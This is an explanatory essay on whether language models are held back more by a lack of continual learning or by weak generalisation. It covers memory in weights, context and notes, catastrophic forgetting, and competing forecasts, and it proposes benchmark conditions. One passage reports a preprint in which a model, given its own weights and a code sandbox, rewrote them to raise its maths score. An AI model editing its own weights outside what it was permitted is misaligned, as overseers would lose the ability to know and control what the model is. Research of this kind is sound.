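# Are language models limited by intelligence or by continual learning? How a generalisation benchmark could decide

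## How a language model learns, and what it keeps

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, trains it further on examples of the behaviour it wants, and then releases it. After release, the model mostly stays the same. People disagree about whether today's models are limited more by this inability to keep learning or by a weak grasp of unfamiliar cases. The argument depends on what a model learns, where that learning is stored and how long it lasts.

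### Where information can sit

Suppose someone tells a model on Monday that a client wants dates written as "9 October 2026" and never as "10/09/2026". On Friday the same person asks for a letter to that client. Whether the model writes the date correctly depends on where, if anywhere, Monday's instruction was stored.

The oldest information in the system is stored in the model's weights. A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry,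 and the American habit of putting the month first in dates. They hold nothing about this client, because the client's wishes weren't in any of the training text.

The company then trains the same weights again, on sample answers and on scored tasks, to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Training usually stops there. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising a model in a chat does not change its weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one exception in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into a training signal and releases new weights as often as every five hours. But all of the model's users share those weights, so this method would be poorly suited to recording one client's taste in dates.

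Monday's instruction goes into the context, which is all the text and other input a model can read while it produces an answer, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any attached documents. If the user returns to the same conversation on Friday, the instruction is still there and the model will probably format the letter correctly. In a fresh session, the instruction is gone, and the model uses whatever format its weights make most likely.

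The longest contexts now hold one to two million tokens, according to Transformer (a token is a word or part of one). Two million tokens is about 25 novels. A longer context lets a model work with more at once, but it does not store anything from one session to the next, as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes. Even if a conversation stays open all week, enough new text can push Monday's line out of the context before Friday.

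The usual workaround is to store notes outside the model. The software around a model, called the harness, supplies its tools, manages its context and stores its notes. If a client states a preference on Monday, the harness writes it to a file and pastes it back into the context on Friday. This is generally what has happened when a chatbot seems to remember someone. The model's weights haven't changed, and it reads the note as if for the first time.

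A model can have a note and still use it badly. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a stored profile of a user who liked, for instance, jokes, emojis or a silly nickname, and then asked for formal messages to people such as a tax agent or a bank loan officer. All ten models could recall every stored preference. Yet GPT-5.2 applied preferences in 41% of the cases where it should have left them out, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 86%. One loan application greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". A prompt telling the models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the rate to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. It hardly reduced Gemini 3 Pro's use of suitable preferences, so much of the problem came from how the software had presented the notes. Newer models have since replaced both, but a model could still make this kind of error on Friday by using the client's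 date format in a letter to an American supplier who wanted the other one.

Finally, someone could train the preference into the weights, using a few hundred sample letters with the date written the way the client prefers. Friday's model would then need no note, but it might also write "9 October 2026" in letters to everybody. An adapter could avoid this problem. It is a small set of extra weights that sits beside the original ones and leaves them unchanged; the most common kind is called LoRA. A company could load the client's adapter for the client's letters and remove it afterwards. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory in a model's own weights from memory in added ones.

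Surveys classify a model's memory differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates memory in the weights, in the context and in outside storage, which fits the Friday letter well enough. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups the weights with the temporary values a model computes while reading its context. That grouping hides a distinction that matters for the letter, because the weights persist after a session while the temporary values are normally lost.

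### Learning from the context

A model can learn a task from its context alone, without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains three dates in one format, each followed by the same date in another, and then a fourth date by itself, the model will usually convert the fourth date, though nobody has stated the rule. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed it in 2020. It is quick, since one or two examples may be enough, but the model loses what it learned when the context is gone.

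Saving the examples in a file brings the ability back next time, but whether that counts as learning is debatable. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it, which also requires the system to adapt and do better on other tasks. For this dispute, continual learning means getting better through a series of experiences while keeping what came before. A harness that reloads one line about dates has kept something, but it would take a test to show whether the system has become any better at serving clients.

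### Learning by changing the weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and narrower set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the material is prompts paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes several attempts at, say, a maths problem without being given an example answer to imitate, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and, in the common versions of the method, the worse ones less likely.

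Either way, the training changes weights that other skills also use. Call the old skills A and the new task B, and write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the model's error on each. With $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, one training step on B is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L_B$ is the direction in which the error on B rises fastest and $\eta$ is a small step size. The error on A appears nowhere in the formula. It changes all the same, by roughly $-\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$. If the two directions roughly agree, practice at B improves A as well. If they conflict, A gets worse, and because the training material contains no examples of A, nothing pulls the weights back. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting, and they have known about it since the late 1980s.

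It is less clear how catastrophic this forgetting is in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the old knowledge as destroyed and recoverable only by retraining. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found milder effects. The study took almost 30 combinations of model and training method and compared answers to each question before and after training, because an average score would hide the loss if a model forgot one president and learned another. It also corrected for guessing, since a model that guesses at random on two-option questions will, on average, get a quarter of them right before training and wrong after, which looks like forgetting. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models tended to forget less.

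Some of the knowledge that seemed lost may still have been in the model. When asked who was president of the United States, a model with extra training on code would give a response and then continue into program code, which sometimes contained the answer. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem, which would be strange if the training had erased the fact. Harmon and colleagues worked with open models of modest size, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so their figures may not hold for the largest systems. Still, a wrong answer after training is poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

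Forgetting also depends on how far training moves the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, under dozens of settings. At equal skill on the new task, the reinforcement-learning versions kept their old abilities nearly intact, while the supervised ones lost a good deal. KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output probabilities on the new task differ from the original model's, predicted the loss. Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence low because it can only strengthen answers the model already produces now and then. In a toy experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the supervised labels that would move the network least, and training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement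 learning did. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was very close in the toy experiment and looser in the language models, where the fitted curve accounted for about 71% of the variation.

Developers have had partial remedies for years. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a method that makes the weights most important to old tasks harder to change. A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes old training material in with the new and so puts $L_A$ back into the update. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes the use of replay on a current open model.

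### Generalisation and transfer distance

Keeping Monday's instruction is a separate problem from generalising it. Generalisation is applying what one has learned from some cases to cases that differ from them, whether slightly or very greatly. Suppose the client explained that it made the rule because its offices in London and Chicago read 10/09 as two different days.

If Friday's letter mentions 4 November, a date that never came up on Monday, the model has to generalise only slightly. It has to generalise a little further if the date belongs in a spreadsheet or a letter in French, though the same rule applies. Now suppose the client wants to arrange a call between the two offices. The date format is no longer relevant, but the reason for the rule is, since "3 o'clock" means different things in London and Chicago, and a good assistant would say which city's time it is using. An engineering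 drawing for building crews in two countries, where a bare "12" might be inches or centimetres, is further still from the original case. It doesn't involve the client, a letter or a date, and shares only the idea that a bare number misleads people who read it by different conventions.

Transfer distance is how much a test case differs from the cases the system learned from, whether in surface, structure or field. It has no natural unit, so whoever builds a test has to choose the changes and defend how they rank them.

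*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) grades generalisation similarly. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has not seen. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met, and in 2019 Chollet credited only living creatures with it. He also asks that a test be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows the task can build the solution in. It is hard to judge how new a task is to a language model. The engineering drawing seems remote from Monday's instruction, but pretraining may well have included a hundred articles about mixed-up units, which would make the distance much shorter.

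Generalising well includes recognising where a rule stops applying. Yoon and colleagues counted jokes that models made in the wrong places. These models had failed to generalise correctly, although they had forgotten nothing.

### Intelligence as skill, or as the getting of it

Chollet argues that skill is a bad guide to machine intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as desired with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He is objecting to an older way of defining machine intelligence by what the machine can do, as when Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, described AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, and the learning is evidence of a general ability, but a chess program may have no other ability.

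So he defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's built-in knowledge, how much practice it got and how different the test is from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up better at them. In his words, skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle benchmarks developed from his paper, likewise defines artificial general intelligence as matching human learning efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest benchmark, which counts how many moves a system needs to solve an environment it has not encountered before.

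The distinction matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. That figure comes from comparing cost with performance, and cost is only a rough stand-in for how much practice a system needed. Still, accuracy scores alone would not have shown the difference.

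Some papers question Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure little more than skill at those puzzles. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful and that others may be valid in other contexts.

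To apply it to a language model, we have to decide what counts as the learner, which he did not have to do in 2019. His formal version separates the learner from the fixed program it produces. In his example, the learner is a training algorithm and its product is the finished network. By that division, a released language model is a product. But in-context learning lets the same unchanged network pick up tasks while it runs, so it is also a learner. Adding a harness with notes makes it a somewhat different learner. A claim that "the model" learns efficiently or badly means little unless we know which of these learners was measured.

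The choice of definition also changes how we judge Friday's mistake. Suppose the letter has the wrong date because the session closed. Judged by skill, the system lacks something any clerk would have, and one saved note fixes that. Judged by efficiency, it did very well on Monday, when it needed to be told only once, but it then failed to keep what it had learned. That failure counts because Chollet includes memory in his definition, and a system that must be told the same thing every week gets little from each telling. Now suppose the note is saved, with the reason included, and the model gets the date right but proposes a call between London and Chicago at "3 o'clock". On the skill view, this is another missing item that another note will fix. On the efficiency view, it is the worse of the two mistakes, because the model had the reason in its context and applied it only to dates. Adding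 more notes would make the assistant more useful but wouldn't make it learn any faster.

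## The competing claims and what each one forecasts

Almost everyone in this dispute would agree that both of Friday's mistakes are real, but they disagree about which will be harder to fix. Some think it is the forgotten date format, and others think it is the call at "3 o'clock". Many people at AI companies expect ordinary progress to fix both, and a few researchers deny that there are two faults. Each camp has made forecasts, and some are now old enough to check.

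### The case for continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that continual learning is the bottleneck. By mid-2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and draft essays with him. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but Patel (2025) rated the results five out of ten, and it bothered him that they didn't improve. His human editors did improve, by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, without anyone having to design training for each one.

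He compares using a model to a saxophone lesson in which a pupil plays once, makes a mistake, and is sent away while the teacher writes down what went wrong. A new pupil then reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

A smaller observation of his is better evidence. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites one and shows it his version. Its next suggestions are often good. The model can evidently pick up his taste from a correction or two, but it loses this when the session ends. If it weren't intelligent enough to infer what he wanted, its later suggestions would be as bad as the first. Summarising the session doesn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary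 had left out the reason for the change.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of this comes from not trying hard enough. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests that if one rewritten paragraph teaches the model Patel's style, every session could open with many of them. A comment beside the code could explain why a program was changed, and the model would see it before deleting anything. Patel had already said that adjusting the instructions never produced anything like an employee's improvement. Neither ran a comparison, so we don't know how much of the lost ability good examples would restore.

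Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection beneath Patel's essay. He accepted that learning might be the limit for podcast work but thought something else limited models at most useful tasks. The programming agents of 2025 couldn't match people who had three hours for a job, and he thought this was because the agents carried out plans badly or were just confused. An engineer three hours into a task has hardly had time to learn on the job, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the argument still applies to any failure early in a task.

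By December 2025, AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this makes little sense if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. One answer is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers but doubts that it applies to most of what people do at work.

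Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing. A new assistant learns to read slides the way that laboratory prepares them, and learns another small task the next day, without anybody building a training program for either.

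But the assistant has not only remembered a few slides and a remark or two; she has understood them well enough to judge slides she has never seen. Patel says the missing system would learn from such feedback "and then generalize, the way a human does". So by December, his complaint about continual learning was partly about generalisation.

### The case for generalisation

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel about continual learning. In the November 2025 interview it refers to, Sutskever also made a more fundamental complaint, that models generalise much worse than people do.

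If that is right, a model that kept training after its release would be a disappointment. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example. Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts the sample efficiency of models in training at about a millionth of a person's. That number is more a figure of speech than a measurement. But even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a client who corrected one letter a week could wait years for the corrections to make much difference, although the model was learning continually. On this view, the model needs a better way to learn, and whether the learning ever pauses is a side issue.

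Both camps have cited how people behave on long tasks. Someone who can't do a task in four hours can often do it in two days, and a step she fumbled at first becomes routine. For the models of 2025, extra time tended to help little once a task passed a certain difficulty. People may do better because they keep what they learn along the way, or because they learn more from each failure. Lost memory is a poor explanation for the models' difficulty when all the work happened in one session, because the model can still read about its earlier failures.

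The companies' spending is also evidence. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, points out that the companies pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. This reminds him of earlier expert systems, for which programmers copied specialists' reasoning into software by hand. A system that generalised as people do should need far fewer examples.

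Still, people who have bet against generalisation have a poor record. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, collected evidence that language models might be incapable of fully general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thought about unfamiliar situations. Its main evidence was a classic puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. Models did badly at it, and when researchers disguised the blocks under other names, even the largest models scored close to zero, which suggested they had been relying on similar puzzles in their training text. Within months the author added a note saying that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions.

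The disguised problems were also confusingly worded. They made the models reason about one object that could "feast" another, which is hard for any English speaker to follow. A second test, a set of problems about planning trips and meetings, was full of errors. In one problem, the official solution used a journey time that the question never gave. A low score may therefore reflect a faulty test, or the limits of a model that will soon be replaced.

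Greenblatt doubts that human learning differs in kind from what models do. People at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which he thinks resembles reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but they have been improving at both. If he is right, weak generalisation will slow progress but not stop it.

### What slow progress in computer use suggests

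In a June 2026 essay, Patel argued more specifically that models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at programming or mathematics. Computer use here means operating websites and applications as an office worker does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. This slow progress is odd because the results are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered from Etsy.

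Patel's explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a company can repeat it many times, in parallel, from the same starting point. To train a programming agent, the company takes a software project with a feature missing, makes a thousand identical copies and has an agent try to add the feature in each.

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why the copies matter. In a common version of the method, $N$ attempts at the same task earn scores $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, and training strengthens or weakens attempt $i$ in proportion to

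$$r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score. A lone attempt is its own average, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Repetition also has to produce some successes. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries needs about a hundred tries, on average, to produce one success worth strengthening.

A company can easily give its agents a hundred tries at a software task by copying the project. A hundred tries on Amazon's real checkout page would require many bots placing orders, and Amazon would block them. The company can build an imitation of Amazon, Gmail or Slack for its agents to practise on, but in mid-2026 each one still took a lot of skilled labour.

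This bears on generalisation because programming agents had already practised an enormous amount. If that had given them general problem-solving skill, they should have needed little more practice to learn to order a lampshade. Patel concludes that models get good at things close to what they have practised, and that they will struggle wherever nobody can build a copy of the task to practise on. An election can't be rerun a thousand times with one speech changed, for example, and a business may take years to show whether its founder chose well, by which time the market has changed. The companies are betting that practice inside data centres will carry over to work like this, which Patel calls an open question.

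Patel makes the argument in an essay about learning on the job, but it supports the case for generalisation at least as much. A model that updated its weights after every real purchase would get one unrepeatable attempt each time and, at present efficiency, would learn very little from it. Pooling the attempts of millions of users would help, and he wants companies to do that. Cursor's frequent retraining is an early example, though Cursor works on code, where models already had plenty of practice.

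Slow progress is only weak evidence for any one cause, because several are plausible. Patel himself mentions other possible causes. Models see much less good material that combines images and text during pretraining, and video fills up the context quickly. In a 2025 version of the argument, he also worried that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Zvi replied that a long job like a tax return breaks into short pieces, most of them routine, and that a trainer can check each piece.

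Patel's theory fits both the slow progress in computer use so far and the quick improvement he expects once models can build the imitation websites themselves, so neither outcome is strong evidence for it. A better test would be to give a trained agent an application unlike any it had practised on. If it did about as well there as on familiar applications, Patel would be wrong about how far training generalises.

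Patel also draws on a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it with long ones. Patel suspects that practice on short tasks doesn't generalise to long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining a technical problem with input length, which is very different from turning programming skill into business sense.

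### The case for more of the same

Some people think neither fault is fundamental. As Patel describes their view, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. It can therefore afford inefficient training if the finished model learns quickly within a session, and models have been getting better at that. Memory may not need a new idea either. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary. If six months of work fitted in the context, the model could learn the job there without changing its weights.

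According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without special effort. *When Memories Get Good* makes a more modest prediction, that better notes and better use of long contexts would make a simple form of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". It describes leaving an irrelevant note about apples for two models to find. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned the apples.

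Past progress partly supports their view. Most of the problems that researchers once considered fundamental in language processing disappeared as models grew, and so did the problem with disguised blocks.

Patel replies that learning within a session, however good, is wasted if it ends with the session. He estimates that between 30% and 50% of a company's computing power is used to answer users, and almost none of that work teaches the model anything. Yet a model encounters an organisation's real habits and its own typical mistakes only when it is in use. He likens the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and gets more classroom exercises instead.

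Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and that robotics would start to work much faster than people expected. As of early December 2026, the forecast looks likely to fail. Much of what companies sell as continual learning is retraining with a better interface. Inc. Russia describes one example, Trajectory, a start-up that has just raised $45 million. Its customers connect a freely available model to their working software, collect feedback and retrain the model automatically. This may well be useful, but the model still needs retraining.

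The most striking research result is further from continual learning than it sounds. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues, who gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some marked answers to maths problems and a place to run code. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began again from the original weights, so the gains never built on each other, as they must in continual learning. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody has yet reproduced the result independently.

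Douglas could still say that frequent retraining is "satisfying" enough, since he set no test for the word. Robotics seems behind his schedule too. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, told the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that he expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by next year, which would be a success for robotics in 2027. Patel (2026) published their conversation in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

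### The case against choosing

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, finds the phrase "continual learning" slightly absurd. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he says that all learning is continual, and that the field needed a special name for it only because it had grown used to machines that stop learning. People and animals act and learn at the same time. He also calls learning a central part of intelligence, so a system that has stopped learning lacks part of its intelligence. According to the interview's summary, he credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence.

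Sutton and Javed, his former student, have a reason for thinking so that doesn't depend on a definition. They hold that the world is far more complicated than any mind or simulator inside it, so whatever a system learns is an approximation. That approximation will keep going wrong in new places, and the system must keep correcting it. If that's true, no amount of generalisation from a finished course of training would be enough. Memory alone wouldn't be enough either, because the corrections have to apply to cases that haven't happened yet. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by methods the pair have developed. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such learners, but have yet to show one working at anything like the scale of today's language models.

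Patel suggests another link between the two abilities. People compress their experience instead of storing it whole, and he thinks that discarding detail helps them generalise. He doesn't envy people who can recall tables of random numbers years later, which is roughly what a model does with its context. If he is right, a good method for moving experience into the weights might also improve generalisation.

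Patel wrote that people are useful mainly for their ability to learn on the job and less for their "raw intelligence". Greenblatt replies that most people would count how fast someone learns a job as part of their intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence over short stretches, as in an IQ test, from intelligence over long ones. The two go together in people, but models have been relatively worse at the long kind. Chollet's definition would also count both as intelligence.

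Even if all this is true, a developer still has to know whether better memory or better training would help more. The misplaced jokes that Yoon and colleagues counted show that a machine can retain something without using it sensibly, even if this is rare in people. There may also be more than two faults. A contributor to the discussion of *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* got the impression that Hassabis wasn't sure he knew everything that was missing, and wondered how anyone could then predict a date.

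### Are the models broadly capable?

A lack of continual learning is the most plausible limit if the models are already good at nearly everything else. In some fields, their ability is now hard to dispute. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

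A better measure of breadth would cover ordinary work, and the most quoted is METR's time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of less than four minutes.

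A sixteen-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length, which is too unreliable to leave it alone with two days of work. The horizon for 80% success is always shorter. The tasks are also self-contained, a program can score most of the results, and the model gets what it needs at the start. They therefore don't test whether a model can learn a client's habits or last month's decisions, which Patel says models can't do. A model could have a very long horizon and still have the fault he describes.

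In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI's progress on real work is less impressive than METR's chart suggests. He compares forecasts built on the chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success in its internal work grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the need for mechanical scoring, which favours neat tasks, and credits METR with knowing about the problem. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but data from real work is the right kind of evidence, and there has been very little of it.

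OpenAI's figures on research work are similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in. The figure doesn't cover what those people did, which would help show what limited the agent. Someone who supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known was making up for missing information. If she repeated something she had already told it, the problem was memory, and if she pointed out that the result made no sense, the problem was something closer to intelligence. A company could find out by logging the reason for each intervention.

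Another benchmark points in the same direction. Zvi noted that the best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that tests agents' work in economically valuable fields. One low score on a new and deliberately hard test proves little, given how quickly models have improved on other benchmarks. But the newest models can become more intelligent without becoming more helpful. In *AI #197*, Zvi judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead.

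It is fair to call language models "broadly capable" at self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. That description is still unproven for the everyday work of a job, and we cannot assume that memory explains any difference between the two.

### From diagnosis to date

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 one would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person. He thought that if progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on Patel's podcast that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if models stalled, because companies could collect the data for each job. In December Patel still expected human-level continual learning to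 take another 5 to 10 years.

He also expected it to matter enormously when it came, because copies of a model could learn thousands of jobs and pool the results, while a person learns one job at a time. Greenblatt gave a similar reason for expecting an abrupt change if sample efficiency ever reached the human level. He estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and he expected companies soon to use $10^{27}$ in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. With that much computation, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would become far more capable than people. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research before models reach human sample efficiency, by compensating with more data and computing power.

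Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepted much of Patel's diagnosis but forecast an earlier date. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI would first become superhuman at programming and then speed up AI research, bringing forward discoveries that otherwise seemed likely to come in 2032. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, continual learning arrives in early 2027 as a crude routine of extra training, weekly at first and later daily. A more elegant method replaces it by the middle of the year.

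Patel used to reject this reasoning. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to build AGI while lacking the learning abilities of a child. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because of progress in fields with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

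But later the same month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his diagnosis that models are held back at work by the learning abilities they lack. The two views are compatible, given the computer-use argument. Much of AI research happens inside a data centre, where a company can repeat an experiment and score the result, so models can practise it in a way that they can't practise running a business. A model might therefore be a poor employee but a very good AI researcher, and its research might then fix the faults that make it a poor employee.

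Kokotajlo and Erdil now agree on most things, but their forecasts are still far apart. In their November conversation, Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Such forecasts depend heavily on how much AI will speed up its own development, so a person's date is a poor guide to whether they think intelligence or continual learning is the deeper fault. We would learn more from an experiment that fixed one fault and left the other alone.

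| Position | Timeline it supports | If the other deficit were fixed | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning is the bottleneck | Human-like learning on the job in the early 2030s, as Patel first forecast; sooner if AI automates AI research | With excellent generalisation but no retention, a model would be brilliant within a session and a newcomer in the next | Models that keep their experience reliably still do no better after six months in a job than in the first week |
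| Generalisation is the bottleneck | No fixed date, since it may need a new way to learn; abrupt progress once somebody finds one | With perfect retention, a model would remember each correction and make the same mistake in a slightly different case | Better memory alone produces large gains on tasks unlike the remembered ones |
| Neither is fundamental | The late 2020s, with useful continual learning in 2026 or 2027 | Fixing either directly would bring forward gains that more training and longer contexts would deliver anyway | More training and longer contexts stop helping on work that nobody can rehearse |
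| The choice is a false one | No date of its own; it depends on when somebody builds an efficient learner that doesn't stop | Fixing one properly should improve the other | Retention improves greatly while performance on unfamiliar cases stays flat, or the reverse |

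## Five test conditions that separate the causes of failure

An experiment that fixes one fault and leaves the other alone has to tell the faults apart, which a single benchmark score can't do. Suppose Friday's letter gets zero because it has the wrong date. The client may never have mentioned dates, or the system may have lost the instruction when the session closed, saved a note and never looked it up, or read the note and ignored it. Each of these causes needs a different repair.

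*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes this problem in a memory system. As the test material got harder, the share of claims the system failed to record rose from 58% to 88%, and it split what it did record into more overlapping fragments. Yet its score on questions about the material stayed near 50%.

A low score can also be blamed on the wrong cause. Coloured-grid puzzles like ARC Prize's are supposed to test abstract reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), researchers had a model describe each puzzle in words before solving it, and scores rose considerably. When they read the models' reasoning, they found that about 80% of the failures came from misreading the picture.

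One remedy is to test the knowledge separately. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, paired questions about clinical trials with probes of the facts needed to answer them. In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a standard dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. For the probe, models judge whether it is correct that this dose is dangerous for her. The main question is whether the treatment can be expected to protect her kidneys. Six models averaged 92% on the probes and 25% on the main questions. They averaged 4% on main questions like this one, where the answer depends on the combination of drug, dose and patient.

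The models evidently had knowledge they didn't use, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Recognising a danger someone has pointed out is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and guessing gets half of the true-or-false probes right. Each kind of task also had only ten examples. A cleaner comparison would keep the question the same and change only what the system is given.

### The same tasks, run five ways

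Suppose a tester invents a client with offices in London and Chicago and a dozen house rules. She writes requests for letters, invoices and schedules, along with a program that marks the results. Every run uses the same tasks and starts from a clean copy of the system, so nothing carries over from one run to another.

In the closed-book run, C, the system gets the request but no information about the client. It will still do some things correctly, because some of the client's conventions, such as writing "9 October 2026", are common among companies. C measures how well the system does from its weights and chance alone.

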